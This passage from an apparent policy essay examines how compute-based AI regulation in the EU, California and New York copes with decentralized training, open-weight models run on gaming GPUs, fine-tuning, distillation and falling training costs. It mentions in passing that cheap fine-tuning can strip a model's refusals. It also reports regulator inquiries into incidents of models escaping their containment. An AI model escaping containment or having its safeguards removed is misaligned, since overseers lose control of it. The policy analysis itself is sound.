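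Large companies may adopt the same methods for a different reason, which is to get enough power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites because no single site could easily supply the power. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet. The distinction matters for enforcement because a company with a dozen giant data centers is as visible as a company with one.

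A public volunteer network is visible too, since it has to advertise for members, but it would be awkward to regulate. New York defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which could cover thousands of volunteers. If training their model took more than 10²⁶ operations, someone in the group would have to publish a report and disclose incidents. With no revenue, the group would be exempt from the safety framework requirement and the largest fines. In practice, a regulator would go to the company that runs the software, and the companies behind today's networks are easy to find.

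### Models that run at home

Most people who want a capable model have no reason to train one, because they can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights. A training threshold may apply to that developer but not to the people who run the model.

Epoch AI found that in August 2025, the best open models that fit on a single RTX 5090, a top gaming card, could match the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier, depending on the test. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent in December 2024. Epoch's comparison seems to be the latest measurement for a single card.

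The real lag is probably longer. Epoch warns that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular tests, and a model that does well on science questions may still fail at a long task. The card's price has also risen from under $2,500 to about $7,000 since then, although people who already own one can run newer models at no extra cost.

Larger open models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It adds in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* that this likely understates the gap, because the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests, but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote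 in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the same coding and agent tasks as the closed models that businesses pay for.

Models of that class usually don't fit on one card. The 16 RTX 5090s needed for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits cost about $112,000. That is too much for most hobbyists, but a small company or a criminal group could easily afford it.

A model can also be very capable without passing a threshold. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B, another model on Epoch's single-card list, on about 36 trillion tokens. The model has 33 billion parameters, so its training took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's limit and far below California's. It scored 67 percent on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-4, which was trained with roughly three times as much compute, scored 31 percent in 2023.

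### Fine-tuning and distillation

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU treats someone who fine-tunes a model as a new provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, a third is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 1,700 years on one RTX 5090. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens, which is enough to stop it from refusing harmful requests, takes about 1/800,000 of that, far below any threshold.

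California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute, so the original developer can't leave them out. But both states define a frontier developer by the compute that the person has personally used or intends to use. On the most natural reading, someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home falls outside that definition.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Under the law, the student's compute total includes the operations used to train it but not the much larger number used to train the teacher, which count toward the teacher's total. In January 2025, researchers at Stanford and other institutions used this method to make a model called s1, training Qwen2.5-32B further on 1,000 questions with reasoning written out by one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, equivalent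 to about 33 hours of computation on one RTX 5090, though ordinary training would require 17 of those cards to hold the model in memory.

In Epoch's data, Qwen2.5-32B scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond and s1 scored 60 percent. Part of the gain came from making s1 think longer before answering. Distillation also needs a capable base model, and Alibaba had already used far more compute to train this one. But distillation lets people with a few gaming cards give a model some of the benefit of a training run they could never have afforded.

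### The falling cost of a given ability

The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as developers find cleaner data, designs that waste less arithmetic and training methods that learn more from each example. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts the gain at around 400 percent a year. If that means five times as much ability-relevant training from the same arithmetic, the compute needed after *t* years is:

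Compute needed = original compute ÷ 5ᵗ

The table applies this to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, with a slower rate of threefold a year for comparison.

| Years from now | Operations, threefold gain | Card-years | Operations, fivefold gain | Card-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 50,000 | 10²⁶ | 50,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 5,600 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 620 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 80 |

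After four years at Ball's rate, 80 RTX 5090s could do in a year what now takes 50,000. Even at the slower rate, the cards needed would fit in a small warehouse. These rates are averages across many kinds of task, and some improvements work only in very large models, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall more slowly. It could also fall faster if someone distills the ability from a stronger model.

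The price of running models has fallen similarly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins contributed to the drop, as did better algorithms.

A fixed threshold therefore becomes both too strict and too lax. Each year, more ordinary companies pass it as they spend more on training, while models trained below it gain abilities that once required 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

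### Changing the rules

European governments have mostly complained about the first problem. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months. France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and letting developers show that their model doesn't belong in the class. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it necessary, but the threshold in the text is still 10²⁵.

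**Lowering the threshold** would account for abilities that come to require less compute. With 2,000 RTX 5090s, a developer could reach 10²⁴ operations in three months. With 200, it could reach 10²³ in the same time, for $1.4 million. The EU already uses 10²³ as a marker for a general-purpose model, which brings lighter duties, according to the European Commission. A low threshold is workable if the duties are light and most developers are honest. However, it doesn't help regulators detect hidden training runs, and every reduction adds more small developers for them to check.

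**Capability tests** measure what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The European Commission can already place a model in the stricter class if its abilities match those of models above the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent experts. The experts took office in June 2026. By November they had contributed questions to the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped their containment, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

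Tests would catch a distilled model or an unusually efficient one, both of which a FLOP count misses. But they need a finished model and someone to examine it, and 36 people can't examine every model that appears online. A developer can estimate FLOP before training but can't know at that point whether a test will bring extra duties. For open-weight models, the biggest weakness of tests is that they have to come before release, because nobody can recall copies from home PCs afterwards.

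Rules based on the developer don't require measuring individual models. Ball argues that companies now update their models almost weekly and that the frontier moves too fast for fixed definitions. He adds that many thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to training after the main run. A regulator that supervised the whole company would see all its models and its internal practices. Ball proposes voluntary supervision by private certifiers, with participating companies protected from some lawsuits. He aims for "a modicum of order" rather than full control.

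The revenue test in the state laws is already a step in this direction. Revenue is easy to audit, but it is a poor measure of risk. A well-funded start-up with no sales could rent enough B300s to perform 10²⁶ operations for about $93 million to $123 million, and most of the duties in California and New York wouldn't apply to it.

A spending test would catch that start-up. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's law had a similar test until lawmakers adopted California's definition. At current rental prices, 10²⁶ operations would cost close to $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the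 amount of compute needed to reach a spending threshold rises along with the frontier, which spares smaller developers. For the same reason, models with a given dangerous ability fall below a spending threshold even sooner than they fall below a FLOP threshold.

Gaming cards strengthen the case for combining these rules. A test based on size or spending can pick out the few companies at the frontier, none of which would train on gaming cards. Capability tests before release are the best available protection against what people can later run or fine-tune at home, because regulators can usually identify the developer but not the eventual users. Even together, these rules don't cover secret training or developers outside a government's reach, including the Chinese companies that release many of the best open models. Regulators would have to rely on informants and luck to find a small secret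 training run.

In SB 53, California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone besides the developer could verify that a model is covered.
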